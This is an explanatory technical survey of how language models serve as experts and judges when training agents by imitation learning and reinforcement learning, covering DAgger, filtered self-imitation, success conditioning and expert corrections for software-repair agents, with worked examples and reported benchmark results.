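# Language models as judges and experts in online imitation learning and reinforcement learning

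## What can a language model supply in place of an expert?

Imitation learning trains an agent to act as an expert does. Reinforcement learning trains it on rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it did. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and picks actions over many steps, such as one that steers a robot or edits a codebase. Both methods need a source of guidance, which for a long time was a person or a program that an engineer had written for the task. Researchers now often use a large language model, which already has general knowledge of kitchens, websites and software. Below, the *learner* is the agent in training, an *expert* is a language model that supplies the action to copy, and a *judge* is one that only marks behaviour as good or bad.

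### One attempt, four signals

Consider the instruction to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, use it to show what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, can work out from general knowledge: the agent has to find the lettuce, slice it, wash it and put it in the fridge, so carrying it to the sink helps and cooking it does not. The setting is close to one that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built, a simulated house in which the agent reads short text descriptions and types commands. (ALFWorld leaves out tasks that involve slicing, so the lettuce is only an illustration.) Suppose the learner does the following:

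1. goes to the counter and picks up a knife
2. slices the lettuce
3. puts the knife down and picks up a slice
4. goes to the microwave
5. heats the slice
6. goes to the fridge
7. puts the slice inside

A *rollout* is the record of one attempt, including the actions and the observations between them. A language model could respond to a rollout in at least four ways.

| Signal | What the model might output |
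|---|---|
| The next action | After step 3: go to the sink. After step 5: go to the sink |
| A yes or no on each action | Yes for steps 1 to 3, no for steps 4 to 7 |
| A verdict on the whole attempt | Failure, because the slice in the fridge is still dirty |
| A preference between two attempts | A second attempt, in which the learner washes the slice but leaves it in the sink, is better than this one |

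The next action is the most specific of these. It covers even the situation after step 5, where the learner stands at the microwave with a warm, dirty slice that a competent cook would never be holding. But it counts harmless variation as disagreement, as it would in step 1 if the expert would have gone to look at the lettuce before fetching the knife. A yes or no on each action handles that case well, but the learner has to discover the sink by itself. A verdict on the whole attempt provides only one bit for seven actions and doesn't show that three of them were fine. A preference can distinguish between two failures that would receive the same verdict.

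In practice, these signals differ mostly in the prompt used to get them. To get a next action, Zhong and colleagues give GPT-4 the task, the history and a list of available actions, and ask what to do. To get judgments, they show it a stretch of up to 20 steps, ask whether the player is on the right track, and have it list the steps that helped. In a side experiment, they ask it to score unfinished attempts from 1 to 5, a graded version of the verdict.

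### Policies, rewards and cloning

A *policy*, written π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. For a language agent, the state is usually the entire history so far, consisting of the task, every earlier action and every observation. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. The history matters in environments like ALFWorld, where an observation describes only the agent's current location and the effect of its last command.

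A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action, and reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. In the lettuce task, the natural reward is 1 when a clean slice reaches the fridge and 0 at every other moment. This reward describes the goal accurately but gives the agent little to learn from. Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on their household tasks with a small network that had to compose its commands token by token. They estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴, and the agent made no real progress. A pretrained language model can already write sensible commands, but it still gets no reward until it has produced the right sequence of them.

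*Behavioural cloning* avoids the search by learning from recordings of an expert doing the task many times. Supervised training adjusts the learner's policy to give high probability to the expert's action in each recorded state. After the recording, the method needs neither the expert nor the simulator.

### Why small errors compound

Cloning trains the learner on states that the expert visited, but in use the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches. One mistake can take it to a state it wasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make another. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called *covariate shift*.

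*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two examples from video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, a learner that cloned a human driver kept falling off. More laps of human driving did not help, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned player had not learned what to do when it stood right against one, and it often got stuck there.

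The classical bound puts a number on this. Let T be the length of the task in steps, and let each step carry a cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the total expected cost of a policy and π* for the expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that *the expert* visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and in the worst case it ruins all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the bound allows 25 units of extra cost out of a possible 50. Cloning does this badly on some problems, so a better proof cannot remove the square for this kind of error measure.

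### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs as follows:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first policy on the result.
2. Run the current policy on the task. At each step the expert takes control with probability β, and otherwise the learner acts.
3. For every state along the way, whoever was in control, record the action that the expert would choose there.
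4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and retrain on the whole collection.
5. Lower β and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The mixing probability β starts at 1, and its average over the rounds has to go to zero. The expert's early help keeps a poor initial policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy will never reach. But if β stays high, most of the states still come from the expert. The analysis in Ross and colleagues is informative about a given round only once β falls below 1/T, which is 2% for a 50-step task. They found that dropping β to zero after the first round often works best, though halving it each round did slightly better in the Mario game. Li and colleagues, who use a language model as the expert, lower the expert's share only to 0.6, which is outside the classical guarantee.

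The guarantee itself replaces one factor of T by a quantity u, the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that *the learner* visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T swaps adds at most u to the total loss, and only when the two disagree. When mistakes are easy to repair, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. For example, a learner that wrongly heats a slice of lettuce can recover if there is more lettuce on the counter. If that was the last slice, no expert can complete the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The two ε's also differ, because the expert's actions may be easy to predict along its own route but hard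 to predict in states the learner reaches by mistake.

In the kart game, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training, each about one lap long. Shridhar and colleagues gave up on reinforcement learning and used DAgger with an expert made of hand-written rules, lowering the expert's share from 100% to 1%. Across all their household tasks, their agent solved 19% of games in familiar rooms and 22% in new ones, compared with 10% and 9% for an agent trained by behavior cloning. Their headline figures of 40% and 37% come from also searching for alternative commands after one failed, so DAgger accounts for only part of that larger gap.

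### How much of the classical argument survives

The contrast between T² and T is less firm than textbooks long suggested. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of it came from how the older analysis measured error. That analysis counted disagreements with the expert step by step, which gives T². Cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language model training already uses, controls the probability of the expert's whole trajectory. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same network at every step, error then grows linearly with T, without further queries. Under these conditions, querying the expert online cannot improve on this result without further assumptions about the available policies.

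Their main results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. A small learner that copies a large language model usually cannot. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that in this case error again grows with the length of the sequence, and that no efficient algorithm is likely to do much better in the worst case. It leaves open how much interactive access to the expert would help.

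Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner which can query the expert in the states the learner itself reaches needs to represent only the expert's *value function*, meaning how much future reward each action leads to if the expert acts from then on. The value function is often simpler than the expert's policy, since an expert may choose arbitrarily between two equally good actions and the value function need not record which. Without such queries or stronger assumptions, no method can rely on the value function alone. Their algorithm beat both cloning and DAgger in control tasks, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. So there is still a case for collecting data from the learner's own states, strongest for small learners and large experts, though it depends less on the length of the task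 than it used to.

### What makes training "online"

In the theoretical papers, online imitation means that the learner can consult the expert during training. For language models, it is more useful to define "online" by where the data come from. Training is online when the learner reaches the states in the data through its own actions, whether or not anyone calls the large model at the time.

Whether training is online does not depend on whether the large model is used during it. Zhong and colleagues have GPT-4 judge a batch of recorded rollouts once, train a small language feedback model to reproduce its judgments, and use the small model to judge everything the learner does from then on. This training is online, even though GPT-4 is not used while the policy improves. If the learner instead cloned a thousand games played by GPT-4, the training would be offline, although GPT-4 would have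 generated all the data.

How often to start sampling from the updated model is also a design choice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, compares two versions of a method that samples answers from a model and trains it on the correct ones. One version takes all its samples from the initial model, and the other samples from the current model throughout training. They did equally well early on, when the two models had hardly diverged, but the version with fresh samples later did clearly better. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) includes one training run that updates its sampling policy 3 times and a reinforcement learning run that does so 300 times.

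### One objective for four methods

Li and colleagues point out that many training methods maximise the same expression,

E[w(s,a) log π(a|s)],

apart from an optional term that keeps the policy from changing too fast. The expectation runs over states s and actions a in the training data, and w(s,a) is a weight. A positive weight makes the action more likely in that state, a larger weight does so more strongly, and a negative weight makes the action less likely. During each update the data and weights stay fixed. Methods then differ in three choices.

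| Method | States come from | Actions come from | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | the expert's rollouts | the expert | 1 |
| DAgger | a mixture of expert and learner, moving towards the learner | the expert | 1 |
| Filtered imitation (author's own derivation) | the learner's rollouts | the learner | 1 if the judge approves, 0 if not |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | the learner's rollouts | the learner | the advantage, which can be negative |

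Li and colleagues have no row for filtered imitation, in which the learner copies only those of its own actions that a judge approves. The row above is this report's own derivation from the procedure of Zhong and colleagues, who minimise the sum of −log π(a|s) over the approved steps. This is the same as summing over all steps with weight 1 for approved steps and 0 for rejected ones. The match is slightly inexact because Zhong and colleagues also keep approved steps from earlier rounds and the original demonstrations. *DeepSeekMath* and a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), give a close parallel for whole answers, with weight 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Both use a check against the known answer in place of a judge.

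The *advantage* in the last row measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, makes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts at the lettuce task succeed, every action in the successful attempts gets a weight of about +1.7 and every action in the failures about −0.6. Filtering on the same verdicts would give weights of 1 and 0. Filtered imitation therefore lowers a bad action's probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of approved ones. If all 8 attempts succeed, GRPO gives every action a weight of zero, while filtered imitation still copies all eight attempts.

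*DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO did better than filtering on fresh samples and attributes the gain to GRPO's graded and negative weights. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of those weights, because GRPO's rewards came from a trained scoring model, while the filter only checked the answer.

The four signals from the lettuce rollout fit into this scheme in different places. A next action from the expert replaces the learner's action as the one to copy. A yes or no on each action sets w for that step, and a verdict on the attempt sets one w for all seven steps. A preference must first be converted into either a reward or a paired update that raises the better attempt and lowers the worse one. If the expert exposes its token probabilities, which many commercial models do not, on-policy distillation is also possible. The learner then keeps its own states and actions, and w is the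 expert's log-probability for the action minus the learner's.

The column for actions also shows a limit of judging. If the learner has never walked to the sink while holding a slice, its rollouts don't contain that step for a judge to approve or give a positive advantage, but an expert can still name the sink as the place to go.

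## How does a learner improve by imitating only its own approved actions?

The method of Zhong and colleagues is an early example of filtered imitation. The language feedback model, a small stand-in for GPT-4, approves or rejects each of the learner's actions. The study dates from early 2024 and uses the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores don't show what agents can do now, but later systems still follow most of the method's steps.

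### Three environments

Zhong and colleagues test the method in three environments where an agent follows written instructions. ALFWorld is the simulated house from the lettuce example. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, such as finding a substance's boiling point or testing whether aluminium foil conducts electricity. In Touchdown, the agent must reach a place in Google Street View images of Manhattan by following directions like "go with the flow of traffic and turn left at the scaffolding". In all three, the agent gets credit only for finishing the task within a fixed number of steps.

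| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a demonstration | 19.7 | 55.1 | 34.2 |
| Average number of plausible actions in a state | 29.9 | about 1,900 | 2.1 |
| Training demonstrations | 3,500 | 3,600 | 6,500 |

### The procedure

1. Clone a base policy from the demonstrations. The policy is FLAN-T5, a Google language model, in its version with 770 million parameters. At each step it scores every available action and takes the most likely one.
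2. Run this policy once in each training environment and record the rollouts.
3. Turn the observations into text. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld already supply text. For Touchdown, an image-matching model called CLIP compares each patch of the street scene with noun phrases from the instructions, and a template lists the matches by direction: a white van straight ahead, a red brick building slightly to the right.
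4. Cut windows of 20 steps from the rollouts and show them to GPT-4, until its answers add up to 100,000 tokens.
5. Parse the answers. A step that GPT-4 lists as helpful gets the label "productive", and every other step in the window gets "not productive".
6. Discard examples from the larger class until the two labels are equally common. Otherwise a model could score well by always giving the more frequent answer.
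7. Train the feedback model, a second 770M FLAN-T5, to predict the label of a single action from the instruction, the recent history and the action.
8. Run the current policy and keep each action for which the feedback model finds "yes" more probable than "no".
9. Add these actions to the demonstrations and to the actions approved in earlier rounds, and retrain the policy on everything.
10. Go back to step 8.

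The short prompt in step 4 introduces a playthrough of a task, such as putting two candles in a drawer. It then gives the last observation before the window and the numbered actions with their results, and ends with a request for a yes or no and a list of helpful steps. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the player closes drawer 6 in step 27 and puts a candle into drawer 1 in step 28. GPT-4's whole answer is "yes" and a list of steps 28 and 29. A dozen or so tokens can therefore label 20 actions, so a budget of 100,000 tokens is enough to label many actions.

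GPT-4 is also given what happened after each action in the window, while the small feedback model is given only the history up to the action. The feedback model therefore has to learn to predict verdicts that GPT-4 reached partly with hindsight.

### How well the small model reproduces GPT-4's verdicts

Zhong and colleagues measure the small feedback model's agreement with GPT-4 with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of actions approved by the small model that GPT-4 also approved) and recall (the fraction of actions approved by GPT-4 that the small model also approved). In environments not seen in training, F1 was 93.2 in ALFWorld, 83.7 in ScienceWorld and only 43.9 in Touchdown. These scores do not show whether GPT-4 was right, which the researchers checked by hand on a small sample.

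Another version was trained to give a reason with each verdict, for example that the player has located the candle. A person can read these reasons and throw out bad training data. This version did almost as well, with F1 scores of 92.0, 82.5 and 42.5.

### What the learner gained

The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
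|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from demonstrations | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus approved actions from training environments | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Plus one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| Plus a second round | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

Practice in the training environments added only one or two points, though this was still better than putting the same amount of GPT-4 use into generating actions to copy. Most of the improvement came when the learner practised in the test environments, with the old feedback model judging its actions and no new demonstrations, rewards or GPT-4 calls. This is plausible because the demonstrations already cover the training environments, so the learner has less to discover there.

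The headline gain of 3.5 to 12.0 points compares one round of adaptation with the cloned policy. The same round added 2.2 to 10.5 points over the policy that had already trained on approved actions. The learner also practised in the same environments used to test it, so the last two rows show how well it adapts to a place where it can rehearse, as a household robot might in its owner's kitchen, and not how it would do in a place it enters for the first time.

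### What the filter does in one state

Suppose that in state s the learner takes action a with probability π(a|s), and that the judge approves this action with probability q(s,a). The approved data then contain each action in proportion to the product of the two. A learner that fits those data exactly ends up with the policy

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) q(s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) q(s,b),

where the sum runs over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule: the new policy is the old one, given that the judge said yes.

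Now sort the actions into good and bad. Assume that the judge approves every good action at the same rate, the true-positive rate TPR, and every bad action at the same rate, the false-positive rate FPR. If g is the share of good actions before the round, then

g_new / (1 − g_new) = g / (1 − g) × TPR / FPR.

Each round of imitation multiplies the odds of a good action by the same ratio, the judge's approval rate for good actions divided by its approval rate for bad ones. If the judge approves 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, that ratio is 4. A learner that acts well 40% of the time starts with odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The odds rise to 2.67 after one round and 10.67 after two, which means that 73% and then 91% of its actions are good. A third round brings the share to 98%. The learner is more reliable than the judge after two rounds, even though the judge still misjudges about a fifth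 of actions.

Since only the ratio matters, a much stricter judge, with approval rates of 0.2 for good actions and 0.05 for bad ones, would produce the same improvement. It would keep just 11% of the learner's steps in the first round, compared with 44%, so the learner would need about four times as many rollouts to collect the same amount of data. Extra rollouts don't make up for a lenient judge. With rates of 0.95 and 0.6, the judge approves nearly every good action, but it also approves so many bad ones that the first round raises the learner's share of good actions only from 40% to 51%.

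The ratio may also explain why the learner improved in Touchdown despite the low F1. Unlike the ratio, F1 depends on how common productive steps are. A judge that approves 80% of productive steps and 20% of unproductive ones has an F1 of 80 if half of all steps are productive, but 44 if one in ten is. The score of 43.9 could therefore come from a useful filter, but Zhong and colleagues do not publish the two rates needed to check.

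Actual training differs from the formula in a few ways. Zhong and colleagues keep the approved actions from earlier rounds, which slows improvement. If the learner in the example visits the state equally often in both rounds and trains on all approved actions so far, it reaches 84% after the second round, not 91%. Their demonstrations slow improvement further where they show the mistake, but help where they show the right action. Their policy also always takes its top-scoring action, so when that action is rejected, the policy has no approved action of its own to imitate in that exact state. The correction then has to come from similar states where the policy took the right action, and "40% good" is best read as a share across states that the network treats alike.

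The weakest assumption is that the rates are equal. If a judge reliably approves a particular bad action, filtering multiplies that action's odds just as it does a good action's.

### The filter or just more practice?

A judge that approved everything would have TPR equal to FPR, so the formula predicts no change. Any improvement from imitating unfiltered rollouts must have another cause. Zhong and colleagues did not compare imitation of filtered and unfiltered rollouts, but Pan, Zhang and colleagues did in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024).

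In one experiment, CogAgent, a model that operates devices from screenshots, made 737 attempts at 80 tasks on Apple's iOS, which it had seen very little of. One model described each screenshot in words, and Mixtral, an open-weight language model, used the descriptions to classify every step as completing the task, making progress or contributing nothing. People agreed with 43 of the 50 classifications they checked. CogAgent then trained only on the steps that completed the task or made progress. On 52 other tasks, its successes rose from 8 to 14, compared with 11 when it trained on all the steps.

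Half of the improvement on iOS thus appeared without a judge, and a difference of three tasks out of 52 is weak evidence for the filter. A larger experiment on Android gives stronger evidence. A different agent practised on 560 tasks and was tested on 96 others. It solved 15 of these before training. Averaged over three training runs, it solved 18.9 after unfiltered self-training and 26.0 after self-training with the filter. About 4 of the 11 extra successes came from self-training alone and 7 from the filter, even though the filter left less data to train on.

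These are early results with weak agents, and imitation without a filter can make a strong agent much worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tunes GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on 1,181 of its own rollouts. The model's average score over several benchmarks rose to 0.421 when the rollouts were filtered for quality, but fell sharply to 0.205 with the same number of unfiltered rollouts. The formula does not predict this loss either, because it describes an ideal learner with unlimited data. Fine-tuning on a thousand rollouts full of mistakes can disrupt abilities the model already had.

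Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, train a planner that generates a short video of a robot doing a task, which a second model converts into movements. The planner practised 12 simulated tasks that were missing from its demonstrations, with 30 attempts per round. When the simulator's own success check filtered the attempts, the success rate rose from 14.7% to 44.2% over four rounds. When a vision-language model filtered them, the rate rose from 17.0% to 38.4%, nearly three-quarters as large a gain. Without a filter, the gain in simulation was marginal.

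On a real robot arm, however, the planner kept improving even without a filter, provided it was combined with a video model trained on internet footage. Luo and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain information about how the scene looks and how objects move. CogAgent may have learned similar things about iOS from its failures, though Pan and colleagues did not test this.

### Verdicts on whole attempts

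Many agent-training pipelines now filter whole rollouts and keep every action in the accepted ones. The idea predates language agents. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists STaR (2022) as an example. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. For open-ended tasks, a judge replaces the answer key.

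The formula for one state still holds, but q(s,a) becomes the probability that the whole attempt succeeds after action a. In a long task, this probability may hardly depend on any single action. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A learner that picks between them at random succeeds in 50% of attempts. After one round of imitating its successes, it picks the better action 50.5% of the time and succeeds in 50.005% of attempts, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Judging single steps can avoid this slow improvement, because a judge that recognises the better action can approve it far more often than the other, however the attempt ends.

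Russo also proves an identity that shows when to expect a large gain from a round. The success probability varies across the actions that the learner takes in a state. The squared ratio of its standard deviation to its mean equals the expected relative gain from improving the choice in that state once and then acting as before. It also equals the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy moves in that state. In the example, it is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. So when exact filtering on true success fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged, which an engineer can detect without running the new policy.

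The same analysis shows that filtered imitation is close to reinforcement learning. If the learner collects fresh rollouts after every gradient step, its update points in the same direction as the update in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Filtered imitation usually takes many steps on each batch, so it needs fewer rollouts.

Russo's guarantee that a round cannot make the policy worse applies when the filter measures true success. When a model is the judge, the guarantee covers only the judge's approval rate, and true success rises only as far as approval tracks it. An experiment in *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the link between approval and success can matter. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, made five attempts at each of 3,278 synthetic office tasks, such as repairing a four-week production plan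 with conflicting records. A judge with a private list of requirements then decided which to keep, and the model trained on 8,957 of its own accepted attempts.

Hao and colleagues compared two versions of the judge that used the same underlying model and the same requirements. One version read only a text summary of the files before and after the attempt, while the other could open the files and write scripts to check the numbers. The scores below come from separate benchmarks of business automation, professional work and legal work.

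| Training data | AutomationBench | JobBench, main | JobBench, easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.3 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| Rollouts accepted by the reading judge | 13.2 | 15.1 | 56.5 | 75.3 |
| Rollouts accepted by the checking judge | 18.3 | 18.5 | 61.1 | 77.9 |

On the three benchmarks where both judges' selections helped, training on the checking judge's selection improved the model about three to four times as much as training on the reading judge's. The checking judge wrote only 11% more tokens per rollout. On AutomationBench, training on the reading judge's selection made the model slightly worse. Both learners started from the same pool of attempts and had the same training budget, so the difference comes from which attempts each judge approved.

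Discarding failed attempts also discards their good steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) try to keep these steps when training on software repair. Claude 4 Sonnet marks the harmful steps in failed attempts. The learner sees the marked steps in the history but is not trained to reproduce them, so it can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The rollouts come from a stronger agent, so this is filtered cloning of an expert rather than self-imitation, but the filtering problem is the same.

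Training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts without any filter solved 28.5% of the benchmark's problems. Dropping the failed attempts gave 30.9%, and keeping them with the harmful steps masked gave 32.2%. When Slinko and colleagues also masked steps in the successful attempts, the result fell to 29.4%. Judging single steps was evidently less useful when a test had already confirmed that the attempt worked. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, does use a judge on successful rollouts, but to mask redundant steps rather than harmful ones.

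Some loops use the judge for more than choosing training data. In *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model holds task-oriented conversations and trains repeatedly on the ones that Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading, rates highly. Prometheus 2 also selects the best checkpoint and determines when training stops. The loop therefore needs no human labels, but no measurement inside it could reveal a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

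### Actions the learner never tries

The formula multiplies an action's old probability by a factor, so an action that the learner never takes stays at zero. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) analyze many rounds of this process, assuming that the filter is true success and the learner fits the data exactly. After any number of rounds, an action's probability is proportional to its probability in the initial policy multiplied by its success probability in each round so far. They prove that in a broad class of problems the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes.

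A language model gives almost every action at least a tiny probability, so it can in principle learn almost any action by imitating its own approved ones. But a rare action can take several rounds to become common, and the learner may stop taking it before then. With the judge from the worked example, a good action that starts at 1% rises to 4% after one round and 14% after two, and doesn't pass 90% until the fifth. These figures assume unlimited data. If the learner visits the state 30 times in a round, there is a 74% chance that it never takes the action, and training on the other actions then tends to make that action even rarer.

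This may be why such loops level off. Luo and colleagues ran theirs for ten rounds and found little improvement after the fifth. They suspect the planner settled on one way of doing each task and kept collecting similar experience, and they propose more exploration.

A learner can explore more by making more attempts where it is weak. *EvoCUA* adjusts the number of attempts at each task to the agent's current success rate on it, so that easy tasks don't use up the budget. But if the learner has a one in a thousand chance of choosing the right action in some state, it needs about a thousand visits to that state to choose it once.

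The alternative is to add behaviour from other sources. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes phone agents from Alibaba that go through repeated rounds of acting, filtering and retraining. To raise the limit on the agent's performance, Zhou and colleagues keep adding new rollouts from human annotators and other agents to the agent's own filtered ones. For the lettuce task, that would mean including a rollout in which a person or another agent takes the slice to the sink.

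## How does a learner improve by copying the actions a language model would take?

An expert can supply an action that the learner has never tried, which filtered imitation cannot do because it only selects among the learner's own actions. The methods below differ in which model controls the agent during practice, and in whether the learner copies the expert's actions or its probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from agents that repair software. One attempt can take up to 80 turns, and an agent that guesses the wrong file early can waste many of them.

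### DAgger for software agents

In the DAgger study by Li and colleagues, a turn is one model response containing reasoning and a tool call, such as searching the code, editing a file or running a test. As in classical DAgger, a random draw determines which model acts at each turn, and the expert labels every turn whichever model acts. Training takes five rounds, each with one attempt at each of 512 tasks. Li and colleagues discard attempts that don't end in a valid patch (a proposed change to the code) and train the learner on the rest in three passes. Each round trains only on its own attempts, whereas classical DAgger would add them to all the earlier data.

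The expert takes each turn with probability 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. A 30-turn attempt in the last round therefore contains about 12 turns by the learner, and their consequences stay in the history. If the learner opens the wrong file at turn 5, the training data include what the expert would have done at turn 5 and how the expert continues at turn 6 with the wrong file open. An attempt can enter the training data without solving its task, because the filter checks only that a valid patch exists.

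The learners are two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for programming. The learners train on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests. Li and colleagues tested the learners on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 similar issues, of which they could run 466. The table gives the percentage of these 466 that each learner solved.

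| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the expert's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The reinforcement learning run used only 293 tasks, so its low score is weak evidence about the method in general. DAgger solved 18 more issues than on-policy distillation with the smaller learner and 17 more with the larger. Either gap could partly be luck, but the methods rank in the same order at both sizes.

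Much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from submitting more patches. The untrained 4B learner submitted a patch for only 52% of the issues, and the cloned learner did so for 98%. The share of submitted patches that solved their issue, a rough measure of patch quality, was 21% for the untrained learner, 23% after cloning, 24% after distillation and 28% after DAgger. By this measure, cloning mostly taught the learner to finish and submit, while DAgger also improved the patches it submitted. The measure is rough because the untrained learner may have submitted patches mainly for the easier issues.

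The cloned learner also had less data. It trained on the expert's solutions to 684 training tasks, whereas DAgger collected up to 2,560 attempts. But more cloning data would probably not have closed the gap. Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples on 100 of the benchmark's issues. Cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%. DAgger also improved quickly, scoring 20% at 3,000 samples, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

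Another test measures how far the 4B learner departs from the expert on histories the learner produced. It uses the reverse KL divergence, defined below, which is zero when both models give every token the same probability. During cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 after the first drop. As covariate shift predicts, beyond some point, more cloning on the expert's own attempts made the learner less like the expert in the situations the learner reached. DAgger's final divergence was about 20% lower than cloning's, a useful but modest gain.

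### Letting the expert finish the attempt

DAgger records the action the expert would take next but doesn't usually test whether that action would have worked. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the expert continue to the end of the task so that tests can check the result.

The learner starts the task alone. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and completes the attempt. The expert receives the history in its own usual format, with no hint that another model wrote the first part. Only attempts that pass the unit tests enter the training data, and the learner trains only on the expert's turns. If the learner submits a patch before the switch, the attempt has no expert turns to copy and is discarded. In one example, the learner spends 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The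 expert then locates it, writes and tests a patch, and solves the issue.

The main experiment uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already been trained to imitate 2,000 solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude is also the expert. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Further training data | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 demonstrations by the expert | 36.0 |
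| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0 |

The learner did better with 1,922 attempts, half of them corrections, than with 3,000 full demonstrations. Early experiments suggested that the mixture works better than corrections alone. This is plausible, because the learner gets no training signal from the turns before the switch, so corrections contain few examples of how to begin. A 7-billion-parameter learner with a weaker expert improved from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of issues.

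Leaving out the learner's turns was essential for the large learner. When Lauffer and colleagues trained it on all turns of the same successful attempts, it solved 31.8% of issues, close to its starting score, instead of 40.0%. An attempt can pass the tests even if the learner spent 20 turns searching aimlessly, and training on all turns reinforces the searching along with the repair. The result also fits their finding that the large learner got worse when it trained on its own successful attempts. For the 7B learner, leaving out its turns made no difference.

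The timing of the switch seems to matter less. Lauffer and colleagues trained a learner on each of three sets of 372 corrections, with 372 demonstrations added to each set. The learner scored 31.0% when the corrections began in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% when they began in turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% when they began in turns 16 to 30. Scores rose slightly with later switches, but only by 8 issues out of 500, and none of these small datasets improved the learner much.

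A separate measurement shows when the learner's histories diverge from the expert's. Each model attempted each of 10 tasks 50 times. An embedding model turned the history at every turn into a vector, and a statistical distance was used to compare the learner's vectors with the expert's. The distance dips slightly until about turn 10, rises steeply until turn 30 and then grows more slowly. The learners had already cloned the expert, so cloning had not removed the shift. Switches between turns 0 and 30 cover the period when the distance rises fastest.

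DAgger's classical guarantee does not apply to correction, because the expert's own actions determine the states after the switch. In Li and colleagues' table, the variant in which the expert finishes the attempt did worse than DAgger at both sizes. But unlike correction, that variant also trains the learner on what the expert would have done before the switch, and it doesn't require the final patch to pass any tests.

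### Copying probabilities instead of actions

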